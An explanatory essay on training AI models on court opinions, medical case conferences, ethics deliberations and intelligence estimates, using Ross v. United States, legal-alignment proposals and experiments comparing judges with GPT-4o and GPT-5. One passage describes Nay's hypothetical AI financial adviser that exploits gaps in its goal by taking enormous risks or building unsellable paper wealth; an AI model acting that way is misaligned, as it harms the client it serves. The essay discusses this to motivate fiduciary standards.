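# Court opinions, case conferences, ethics deliberations and intelligence estimates as training data for AI judgment

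## Four kinds of record and how a model can be trained on them

A deliberation record is a document in which an institution states a decision or assessment and the reasons for it. Courts publish opinions, teaching hospitals publish case conferences, ethics committees write up their advice, and intelligence agencies issue estimates. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and in these documents people give their reasons for difficult decisions. Whether a model trained on them learns to judge well depends a good deal on the kind of record and the kind of training.

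In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided, by two votes to one, Niya Ross's appeal against her conviction for cruelty to animals. She had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a day that reached 98°F (37°C), with all four windows open three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog well before Ross came back. The animal control officer thought Cinnamon looked fine, but he testified that if she had stayed in the car longer, "it could definitely have been fatal".

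The appeal judges had to decide whether any rational judge of the facts, reading the evidence in the government's favour, could have found Ross guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, not whether they would have convicted Ross themselves. Judge Shanker wrote the majority opinion, which gives the reasons of the judges whose view decided the case. Shanker wrote that common sense cannot substitute for evidence, and nobody had proved how hot the car was inside or that the dog showed signs of heat distress. Judge Deahl wrote a dissent, an opinion in which a judge explains why they disagree with the decision. Deahl thought it was common knowledge that parked cars get far hotter than the air outside, and that the officer's eight years on the job supplied whatever else the trial judge needed.

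A model might learn from these opinions to check what a party has proved before drawing an inference from it, or it might learn only how a confident judge writes. The two opinions disagree even about the police video. Shanker thought it seemed to show a car in the shade, while Deahl saw a car facing directly into the sun.

### Uncertain facts, vague rules, conflicting values

Judgment under ambiguity means deciding well when facts are uncertain, a rule is vague, or values conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart on two handicaps of anyone who tries to regulate the future, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The second handicap covers both vague rules and conflicting values, which are worth separating because each gives a model different things to learn from.

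The temperature inside Ross's car that afternoon is an uncertain fact. It had a definite value, and a thermometer on the seat would have settled the argument about it. More information removes this kind of uncertainty, at least in principle.

The standard example of a vague rule is Hart's ban on vehicles in a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and around it a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, which might include bicycles. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for, and that this holds even for cases that look clear. The doubt about the truck remains even though everyone knows all the facts. The Washington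 statute's requirement of "proper" protection from the weather is similarly vague.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes an example of conflicting values from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940 wants to join the fight, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. Some philosophers think the choice is hard because the consequences are uncertain, and that the student should go if he knows he would make a difference to the war. Others think his two obligations are equally strong and that predicting the consequences would not help him. A fixed ranking of principles doesn't help much either, because preventing harm may matter more than keeping a promise in one case but less in another, where the harm is slight and the promise important.

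So people can disagree about which kind of doubt they are facing, and the classification matters when scoring a model's answer. A disputed fact may be established later, and a vague rule can be scored against once someone with authority decides what it means. In the case of Sartre's student, there may be nothing to score against except other people's conclusions.

### Who writes the records, and when

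The four kinds of record differ most in when their authors write and in whether anyone later finds out who was right.

| Record | Who writes it | When | For whom | Is disagreement preserved? | Does the right answer become known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion | A judge for the majority; others may add opinions | After the judges have voted | The parties, lower courts, later judges | Yes, in signed dissents, though some countries' courts publish none | Rarely; the ruling has authority, but no later event confirms it |
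| Medical case conference | An expert physician, whose talk editors transcribe | The expert reasons before hearing the diagnosis; print follows | Physicians who want to learn | In part; rival diagnoses appear, mostly as one expert's list | Usually, for the diagnosis |
| Ethics committee deliberation | Clinicians with, for example, a lawyer, a chaplain or lay members | Often while the choice is still open | The treating team, patient and family; for national bodies, the public | Unevenly; many committees give one joint recommendation | Almost never |
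| Published intelligence estimate | Analysts, often from several agencies | Before the events in question | Heads of government and their advisers | Often in US estimates, where an agency can record its dissent | Sometimes, years later and in part |

A court opinion explains a decision and also serves as precedent for later judges. Caputo writes that where past cases support more than one answer, the judge chooses among them by considerations such as justice, equity or policy. Caputo calls the extent to which these, or less suitable considerations, outweigh precedent "hotly debated and difficult to determine". Another limitation is that an opinion can decide a case without resolving every fact. In *Ross*, the judgment settles Ross's conviction, but the temperature in the car remains unknown.

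Of the four kinds of record, medical case conferences are the most like an exam with an answer key. The best-known series, from the Massachusetts General Hospital, appears in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, an expert hears only the patient's history and first test results, then argues for a differential diagnosis (a list of the diseases that could explain the case) and a final one. The published transcript is lightly edited and generally ends with a diagnosis that pathology has confirmed. The physician Richard Cabot introduced the format in 1923, and it was always meant for teaching. The cases are real but highly curated, and they demonstrate an idealized process of reasoning, according to *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). Still, unlike the author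 of a majority opinion, the expert commits to an answer in front of colleagues before learning whether it is correct.

The answer key still has gaps. *Hx2Dx* (2026), a test of diagnostic conversation built on 1,000 of the journal's case reports, reports that tissue examination or other definitive testing frequently confirmed the final diagnosis, which implies that some diagnoses were not confirmed this way. *AI Consilium* (2026) draws on the same hospital series, which favours unusual and difficult patients (selection bias, a systematic difference between recorded cases and all cases). It checks a model's diagnosis against the published one but does not treat the published diagnosis as a complete guide to management (what to do next for the patient). Much of a doctor's judgment goes into management, and the conference often provides no answer to check those decisions against.

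Unlike judges, who write opinions after the events of a case, intelligence analysts write estimates before the events they forecast, so the wording cannot reveal the outcome. A record written afterwards can reveal it, a fault known as hindsight leakage. But governments keep most estimates secret for years, and by the time one is released, a model's training data may well include accounts of what happened.

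Court opinions are also easier to obtain than records of ethics deliberations, which is one reason so much of the research concerns law. Courts publish in bulk, while hospital ethics committees mostly write for a confidential patient file. The limits on what courts publish vary by country. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) compared these limits and found that German judgments omit all identifying information, while American federal courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases.

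### The same decision in four training formats

Training on court opinions can mean several quite different procedures, and *Ross* looks different in each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from a very large collection of text to predict each next piece, usually a word or part of a word, from what came before. Caputo's example is "Once upon a", which a model will probably continue with "time". The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so it is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Ordinary pretraining collections already contain a great deal of case law, and Henderson and Krass's team assembled about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources for pretraining, among other purposes. They suggested that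 a well-designed procedure for instilling reasoning by analogy ought to carry over to other domains, and offered the collection as a way to test that within law.

In this format, the training example is the full text of *Ross*. The model has to predict both the majority's "we reverse" and, some forty pages later, the dissent's "I would affirm", and the training procedure doesn't mark either as the better answer. It also has to predict several pages in between by the third judge, Howard, who joined the majority and wrote separately about courts' use of AI tools because both colleagues had put questions to ChatGPT. Each word of those pages counts as much as a word of the argument about the dog. The order of the text matters more, because Shanker announces the reversal on the second page and only then argues for it. The model therefore sees the result before it predicts the argument, which trains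 it to give reasons for a known conclusion.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it lets an editor change the order of the material. The question would contain the evidence, the statute and the standard the appeal court applies, followed by the reasons and then the answer, "reverse". The model then has to get from the evidence to the result. But somebody has to write the question, which reopens the dispute about the video. Copying the majority's summary would include its statement that the car stood in the shade of a tree, which favours acquittal, while copying the dissent's opening would favour conviction. The fairest source is probably the trial testimony and the video itself. The editor could also add a second example with Deahl's reasons and the answer "affirm", or use a soft label that puts two thirds of the probability on one result and one third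 on the other.

Medical datasets show how much this editing affects the training data. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) includes a rubric for picking out case reports that resemble textbook teaching cases. The rubric rates from 1 to 5 how thorough the presentation is and how openly the author reasons, and it checks for an explicit differential and a clearly named final diagnosis. These criteria are sensible for teaching diagnosis, but they favour cases that ended in an answer over cases that stayed doubtful.

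A model can be fine-tuned on plain documents as well as on questions and answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They trained some models on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, and others on the same content rewritten as conversations. The document-trained models did better on factual recall and on tests for made-up answers, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers think models pick up knowledge mainly from documents and learn how to use it mainly from conversations. If that holds for law, raw opinions would suit teaching a model what courts have held, and the question format would suit practice in deciding cases. The inference is tentative, because a company's account of its own model is very different from an appeal judgment.

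Reinforcement learning does not require reasons written by people. The model writes its own answer, a program scores it, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. For *Ross*, the obvious score is 1 for "reverse" and 0 for "affirm". An answer that reproduced Deahl's whole argument would score 0, while one that reversed for an absurd reason would score 1. Because there are only two possible results, random guessing would score 1 about half the time. The score also treats a split decision (one with at least one dissent) the same as a unanimous one. Diagnosis suits this method better because a model is unlikely to guess the right disease out of thousands. *Hx2Dx* grades final diagnoses as correct, partial or incorrect to test models, and a developer could use the same grades as a training score.

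The remaining route involves no training. The system looks up past cases when it has to answer and gives them to the model. Suppose a new defendant left a cat in a shaded van on an 88-degree day. A search might return *Ross* and an older case that its judges argued over, in which the same court reversed the conviction of an owner whose German shepherd had spent about five hours outdoors at roughly 25 degrees Fahrenheit. The majority in *Ross* took from the older case the requirement that evidence concern the particular dog on the particular occasion. Deahl answered that some breeds are well known to withstand severe cold, but none can safely sit in a hot car. The model has to decide which similarities between cases matter, as the majority and Deahl did.

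Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe research that builds repositories of earlier decisions to guide AI systems in this way. They also list cost, and how quickly a system can follow changes in the law, among the reasons to choose one intervention over another. Looking cases up does well on both. If a later court overruled *Ross*, an operator could flag or remove one file, while a model trained on the opinion would need correcting. But retrieving the file does not give the model the skill of comparing cases, which it must have learned earlier.

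There are three views on training models with these records. The first, which Caputo and Kolt's group develop for law, is that the records and methods of courts can teach a model to judge where rules don't settle the answer. The second is that written reasons are largely post-hoc rationalizations, given after a decision they did not produce, so a model trained on them learns to justify decisions. The third is that deliberation written specially for the model works better than institutional records. Kutasov and colleagues support this view only indirectly. They found that model-written examples which explain good conduct worked better than examples which merely show it, but they did not compare either kind with institutional records. The three views differ on whether the stated reasons actually produced the decisions, whether anyone can correct for hindsight and for the unusual selection of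 cases that get recorded, and whether skill gained on one kind of record transfers to tasks absent from the training data.

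## The view that court reasoning can teach judgment

Kolt and colleagues survey a field they call legal alignment. Alignment means deciding how AI systems ought to behave and then getting them to behave that way, and the group see three ways law could help. Developers could borrow its content, so that a system writing advertisements avoids fraud because the law forbids it. They could borrow its methods, so that a system interprets a vague instruction as a court would interpret a statute. Or they could borrow its structures, so that an assistant with access to someone's bank account owes that person the duties of a trustee.

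The group's proposal to borrow legal methods is the one that bears on judgment under ambiguity. In one of their examples, an operator has told a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs some anonymous social media accounts. The instruction leaves open whether combining public facts can invade someone's privacy. A system using legal methods would look for decisions on similar requests and ask what the operator wanted the instruction to achieve. The group suggest training such a system on curated datasets of legal reasoning and of canons of construction, the maxims that courts use to resolve ambiguities in statutes. They also suggest adding more opinions, lawyers' briefs and reasoning guides to pretraining data, or repeating such documents so that they have more influence. The group report no results for these proposals and say that, for the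 most part, only testing will show how robust each one is.

Kolt's group call law a "lower bound" for good behaviour, since many questions people care about fall outside it. That limit matters most if the aim is to borrow law's content. No statute settled whether Sartre's student should join the fight or stay with his mother, but he might still have learned something from comparing his case with others. The view then rests on the claim that skill at comparing cases transfers from law to ordinary life, and court opinions are an odd place to practise for ordinary life. The appeal judges in *Ross* did not have to decide whether Ross had treated her dog badly, or what the passer-by ought to have done about the barking. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would get a lot of practice in applying standards of proof and much less in choosing what to do.

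### The argument from how courts work

The argument that Kolt's group and Caputo make for courts comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts publish their reasons, so anyone can examine them.
2. Other people contest those reasons. Lawyers argue both sides beforehand, and later courts test the result on new disputes.
3. The reasons concern particular facts, in more detail than a general principle can.
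4. Courts belong to a system that the public accepts as legitimate.
5. So a model trained on their reasons will learn to decide well where the rules don't settle the answer.

None of these papers states the conclusion this flatly, but training on court reasoning would have little point if it were false. Companies that write principles for their models can match part of what courts offer, and their documents have grown longer and more detailed. Kolt's group objects that the public still has little say in these documents, and that they contain far fewer worked applications than case law.

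The premise about legitimacy gives the conclusion the least support, because it concerns who has the right to settle a dispute, while the conclusion is about whether a model will reason well. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes. The opinion was public, concerned a particular woman, and came from a court whose authority few people doubted. Caputo recounts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism that Holmes began with a very general principle, the public welfare, and then found analogies for the result he already preferred.

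Kolt's group don't treat legitimacy as sufficient either. They write that a well-aligned system must refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. Somebody therefore has to decide which opinions belong in a "curated" dataset, and can't make that choice on the courts' authority alone. Later judges help by criticising bad reasoning and sometimes overruling it, but only after the fact, and an editor who relies on their criticism still has to attach it to the earlier opinion.

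### How three cases give a rule its meaning

The premise about particular facts is more useful, as a chain of invented cases shows. Suppose a town council adopts Hart's rule against vehicles in the park and says nothing more, and three people then end up in court over it.

| What the person was riding | Motor? | Noisy? | Fast enough to injure someone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle on the footpath | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
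| A powered wheelchair at walking pace | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| An electric bicycle at 30 km/h | Yes | No | Yes | Forbidden |

After the motorcycle case, the rule might cover anything with a motor, anything noisy or anything dangerous. The wheelchair case eliminates the reading based on motors, but noise and danger both still fit. The electric bicycle is quiet and fast, so those two readings give opposite answers, and the earlier decisions support either. The court forbids the bicycle and explains that the council wanted people to be able to walk in the park safely. With that explanation, a lawyer can also answer Fuller's question about the military truck on its pedestal. The rule allows the truck because it doesn't move and so won't endanger people walking.

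A model trained only on the last column of the table couldn't learn which rule the court applied. The three results fit the rule about danger, but they also fit a rule that forbids riding for pleasure and allows riding out of need. A courier on a fast electric bicycle could cross the park under the second rule but not under the first. The court's explanation shows which rule it applied, and this is the best reason for training on whole opinions instead of lists of outcomes.

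Caputo adds that opinions usually contain more facts than the decision needs, and that the extra facts are useful in later cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Supreme Court set the rule for defamation of a private person as opposed to a public figure. The opinion describes Gertz's position and explains which parts of it bear on whether he was a public figure, so lawyers in later cases can compare their own clients with him.

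Courts also abandon rules. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919) the Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", and in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) it replaced that test with one of "imminent lawless action". Caputo thinks the change shows which features of the older cases the court had come to regard as important. A model could learn this only if its training data let it connect the two opinions, because *Schenck* on its own appears to be current law.

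Some legal terms have gathered meaning from a very large number of cases. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) was an early attempt to measure whether models had absorbed one such term. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or an investment adviser, whom the law requires to act in another person's interest. Nay imagines an AI adviser that is told to maximise a client's wealth at retirement and takes enormous risks to do it. When the designers change the goal to a high probability of a comfortable minimum, the adviser builds up paper wealth that the client can't sell without destroying its value. Because each repair to the rule leaves another gap, Nay proposes adding an instruction to act as a fiduciary. Courts have already judged a vast number of actions by alleged fiduciaries, and the word's meaning reflects those judgments.

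Nay turned US court opinions into thousands of test labels and tested three OpenAI models on them. A model from the 2020 paper on GPT-3 was right 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The newest model in January 2023 was right 78% of the time, and the release before it 73%. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They suggest that general training had taught models something about how courts apply the standard, without any special training for it. But a model can recognise a breach of duty in a court's account of it and still commit one when it manages money. The opinions were also public, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data.

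### Judges and models compared

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* offers a more ambitious reason to expect models to learn from courts. Caputo argues that a language model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt much as a judge extends the pattern of earlier decisions to a new case. Both have trouble when those data or decisions support more than one answer. Legal theorists have long argued about what a judge should do in such cases, and Caputo matches two of their answers to two methods of alignment.

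Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should apply two tests to each possible reading of the law. The reading must fit most of the important earlier decisions, and among the readings that fit, the judge should choose the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light. Caputo compares this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become fine-tuning data. A model then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Caputo likens pretraining to the test of fit and training on principles to the moral test.

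The comparison is loose, as Caputo says. Dworkin's judge rejects a reading that expresses no principle of justice, even if it matches the precedents, whereas pretraining fits the model to nearly all of its training text. The principles also remain vague. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity, and Caputo reports that the model behaved rather well. But the researchers conceded that this left the interpretation to the model, and so presumably to whatever its pretraining data contained. Caputo would rank the principles, so that, for example, majority opinion normally prevails but gives way when basic rights are at stake, and would attach decided examples to each one.

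Sunstein starts from cases. People who disagree about justice in general can often agree on what to do in a particular case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, Caputo suggests that people might agree that online services should treat children differently from adults without agreeing on why. But any two cases are alike in endlessly many ways. A motorcycle and an electric bicycle in a park both have two wheels, for instance, but so might a wheelchair. Sunstein eventually accepted that choosing which similarity matters requires some principle from outside the cases. Caputo concludes that principles and cases depend on each other, and that a model should learn from both.

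This argument is convincing about why a model needs more than a list of rules, but it is weaker support for training on court opinions in particular. Even if judges and models face the same problem, judges' writings may not be the best material for solving it. Most of Caputo's practical suggestions have a model generate new cases and members of the public deliberate over them, instead of using existing judgments. This is closer to the view that deliberation should be written specifically for training.

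Caputo also limits the comparison to common-law countries, such as the United States, where a single precedent can bind later courts. In civil-law countries, which rely more on legal codes, precedent typically gains comparable weight only after a long series of similar decisions, if at all. Kolt's group discuss jurisdiction as a question of which law a system should follow. It might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers or developer are, or where the people it affects live, and they suggest that it consult a regularly updated database for each jurisdiction. A database could supply a local rule such as a speed limit, but a habit of arguing from single precedents is harder to replace, and a model that learned it from American opinions would presumably use it everywhere.

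### Ambiguity in the principles that companies write

The case for legal methods would be weak if models already agreed on what their principles meant. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and reworded each as a rule, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with the rules.

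For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Two rules divided the panel in more than 85% of conversations. One required a reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The second rule is hard to apply because most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, and the rule leaves unclear whether a reply about spreadsheets breaks it.

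To measure disagreement more finely, He and colleagues used entropy. If a share *p* of the five judges say a reply complies, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. They then tried two remedies, each with a counterpart in law.

One remedy was to give the judges instructions for interpreting the rules. The team wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice. One was to read a rule narrowly, keeping to its text, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. The other ten came from more specific canons. The team tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the panel most. For every rule, entropy was highest or close to the highest when the judges had no strategy. Almost any strategy helped with a rule against making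 unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature or government agency might. One model played all the judges by applying each of the 12 strategies in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wording. Average entropy for the rule on overall threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when its text became "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". For the rule that replies "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the quoted words became "must not promote or condone".

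Rewording a rule so that readers agree on how to apply it can change what it requires, as the torture rule shows. A strict reader might say that a cake recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but every reader can see that it follows the new one because it doesn't promote torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the new rule no longer requires a model to object when a user defends torture, and a lawyer would certainly call that a change. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments need not be closer to what the rule's author intended.

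So legal methods can make models agree more often, even on rules that have little to do with law, which supports borrowing those methods. But agreement doesn't show that the models judged better, since five judges can agree on a bad reading. The experiment also gave the models the strategies as written instructions, with no extra training on court opinions. Studies that did train models on legal records need separate treatment.

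### Looking precedents up

Some researchers inspired by case law avoid training altogether. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a collection of decided cases that an AI system could consult, and began building one for requests for legal advice. They gathered 33 starting cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

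Twenty legal experts, most of them practising lawyers, discussed the cases in six online workshops. For each case they considered five types of reply: a warning about content policy, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer and a follow-up question. They explained which facts would affect their choice. For the game company, these included whether children played the games and whether the advertisers collected data too. GPT-4 wrote variations on each case by changing one such fact at a time. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it without sharing it, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step of the design, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be, and can edit cases that make no sense.

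The variations work like the chain of park cases, except that the researchers control them. If people's ratings change when the advertisers start sharing data and nothing else about the case changes, then sharing matters. Such clean comparisons are almost never available in real litigation. Feng and colleagues also see an advantage in keeping the collection outside the model, because a community can then use it with a different one. Caputo, who began working with the team after writing *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that the experts decide in advance which facts to vary, so a fact that none of them thought of never gets tested.

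Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang's related method, case law grounding, also uses precedents to guide new decisions by people or AI systems. Neither project trains a model on the precedents, so neither tests whether a model can learn judgment from them.

A case repository also leaves out much of what makes a court opinion worth training on. Each entry pairs a case with a judgment about which replies are appropriate, and preserves the experts' reasoning mainly as a list of facts to vary. Feng's team also suspect that ambiguous cases, such as those missing a key detail, make poor precedents. Excluding them is sensible for a system that looks up answers, but it removes some of the most useful material for teaching judgment under ambiguity. A trial court has to decide the ambiguous cases that come before it, even when details are missing, and often has to explain how it decided them. The explanation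 is valuable training data if it describes what led the judge to the decision, but Caputo grants that neither Dworkin nor Sunstein found a way to rule out post-hoc rationalization.

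## The view that written reasons justify decisions made on other grounds

Some judges have said that they reach the result first and find the reasons later. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, said this in his 1929 essay "The Judgment Intuitive". *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an account of the essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes how his habits changed. Hutcheson at first had what he called "a slot machine mind", searching for the right legal category and worshipping it. After eleven years on the bench, he would study the record, let his imagination play and wait for a hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" connecting the question to a decision. He turned to the statutes and precedents only afterwards, to find reasons that supported the conclusion he had already reached.

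Hutcheson was one of the legal realists, who wanted to explain what courts do and distrusted the courts' own explanations. Jerome Frank, another realist, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that people, including judges, usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Richard Posner expressed a similar attitude in a 2017 newspaper interview quoted in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*. Posner, who had just retired as a federal appeals judge, said he first asked what a sensible resolution would be and then checked whether a Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He said such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around".

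The realists' claim is about what causes decisions, not what justifies them. A consideration causes a decision if the judge would have decided differently without it. It justifies the decision if it supports the result, no matter when the judge thought of it. Suppose a judge in *Ross* had voted to convict out of love for dogs, and had then written that everyone knows how hot parked cars get. Love of dogs would have caused the vote, but the point about parked cars would support the conviction just as well. A model trained on the opinion would be exposed only to the point about parked cars.

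The facts in an opinion, like the reasons, may be written to justify the decision. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, reviewed 171 papers on language technology and law and found that a fifth dealt with predicting judgments. Researchers typically take the facts of a case from the court's opinion and have a model predict the ruling. Mahari and colleagues object that judges usually write this account with an outcome in mind, so the facts aren't neutral. The dispute over the shade in *Ross* suggests the same. A model that predicts rulings from such facts may have learned mainly how judges describe a case they are about to dismiss.

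### An experiment with federal judges

Hutcheson could report only on himself, and ordinary court records can't show whether he was typical, because real cases differ in too many ways. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, avoided this problem by giving US federal judges nearly identical cases. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

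The defendant was a general whose army had supplied an armed group in the Bosnian war with ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries. He knew the group was attacking civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting its crimes. Both sides agreed on these facts but disagreed on one point of law, whether help counts as aiding and abetting only if the helper "specifically directed" it at the crimes. The general had not done that, so he would go free if the law required it.

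Spamann and Klöhn randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants, whose characters have no bearing on what "aiding and abetting" means. Ante Horvat was a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who led a nationalist party and had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

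Each judge also received one of two precedents. *Vasiljević*, which favoured the defendant, included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting, while the court in *Šainović* said that the law did not require specific direction. A careful lawyer could have discounted either one, because the court in *Vasiljević* gave its definition only to contrast aiding and abetting with another kind of liability, and *Šainović* dealt with a commander who had helped soldiers of his own army.

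Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* reproduces every judge's vote and reasons, and the votes come out as follows.

| Convictions upheld | Precedent against conviction | Precedent for conviction | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

Judges upheld the conviction 87% of the time for Vuković and 41% of the time for Horvat. The precedent made almost no difference, and the small difference it did make ran the wrong way, with 61% upholding when it favoured conviction and 64% when it didn't. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. (The table has 32 judges, but later papers on the experiment count 31.)

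The judges' written reasons dealt with the statute, the precedent and the consequences of punishing people who supply foreign armies. No judge cited the defendant's character as a reason. The nearest exception is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

Twenty judges mentioned the precedent they had received, and ten of those declined to follow it. One judge who had *Vasiljević* called its language "merely dicta and not controlling", dicta being remarks that a court did not need to make to decide its case. Another, who had *Šainović*, admitted that its statement was also dicta and proposed making it binding law. Both judges upheld the conviction. Both arguments are respectable, and the judges may have been sincere. One can see the defendant's influence only by comparing all the Horvat judges with all the Vuković judges, so an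 editor who read opinions one at a time could not identify the rationalized ones and keep them out of a training set.

### How far the result holds up

Three of the votes contradict the reasons given for them, and Spamann and Klöhn flag these votes as apparent slips. If one counts those judges by their reasons, 9 of 17 Horvat judges and 14 of 15 Vuković judges affirm the conviction, which still leaves a gap of about 40 percentage points. The cause of the gap is less clear. "Sympathy" is a loose name for the effect of several differences between the defendants, who differed in nationality and politics as well as in remorse. Horvat had also worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, so American judges may have seen him as an ally.

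A larger version of the experiment gives more reason for caution. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 299 judges from seven countries, including the Americans. The gap between the defendants shrank to nine points, with a *p*-value of 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Without the Americans, the gap in the other six countries was presumably smaller still.

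Precedent had no clear effect in the larger experiment either. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. They upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent pointed the other way (*p* = 0.16). Spamann and colleagues don't conclude that law never matters. Every US court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had earlier ruled the other way. But that decision is clear, and lower courts know that a higher court will reverse them if they ignore it. In cases without such a ruling, the results support the suspicion that judges cite precedents more than they follow them.

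In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. So the realists' claim that the law a judge cites often isn't what decided the case has held up better than the claim that sympathy decides cases.

Opinions can also leave out a legitimate influence. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that precedent affected the decisions of Chinese judges, though they rarely mentioned it in their reasons. A model trained on those reasons would learn to give precedent too little weight, while one trained on the American reasons would learn to give it too much.

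### The same cases given to language models

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the result with the American judges. Posner and Saran call this formalism, deciding by rule and precedent while setting aside sympathy and other considerations outside the law.

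Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, lists some of the prompts. One asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary's conclusion that formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture" goes well beyond the evidence, because a few prompts failed to change the behaviour but further training might have changed it easily.

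In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the car accident experiment with GPT-5. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* outlines the case, in which someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. The court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies, a question known as choice of law. The experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule ties the answer to a definite fact, such as the place of the accident, while a standard requires the court to weigh several connections.

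Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

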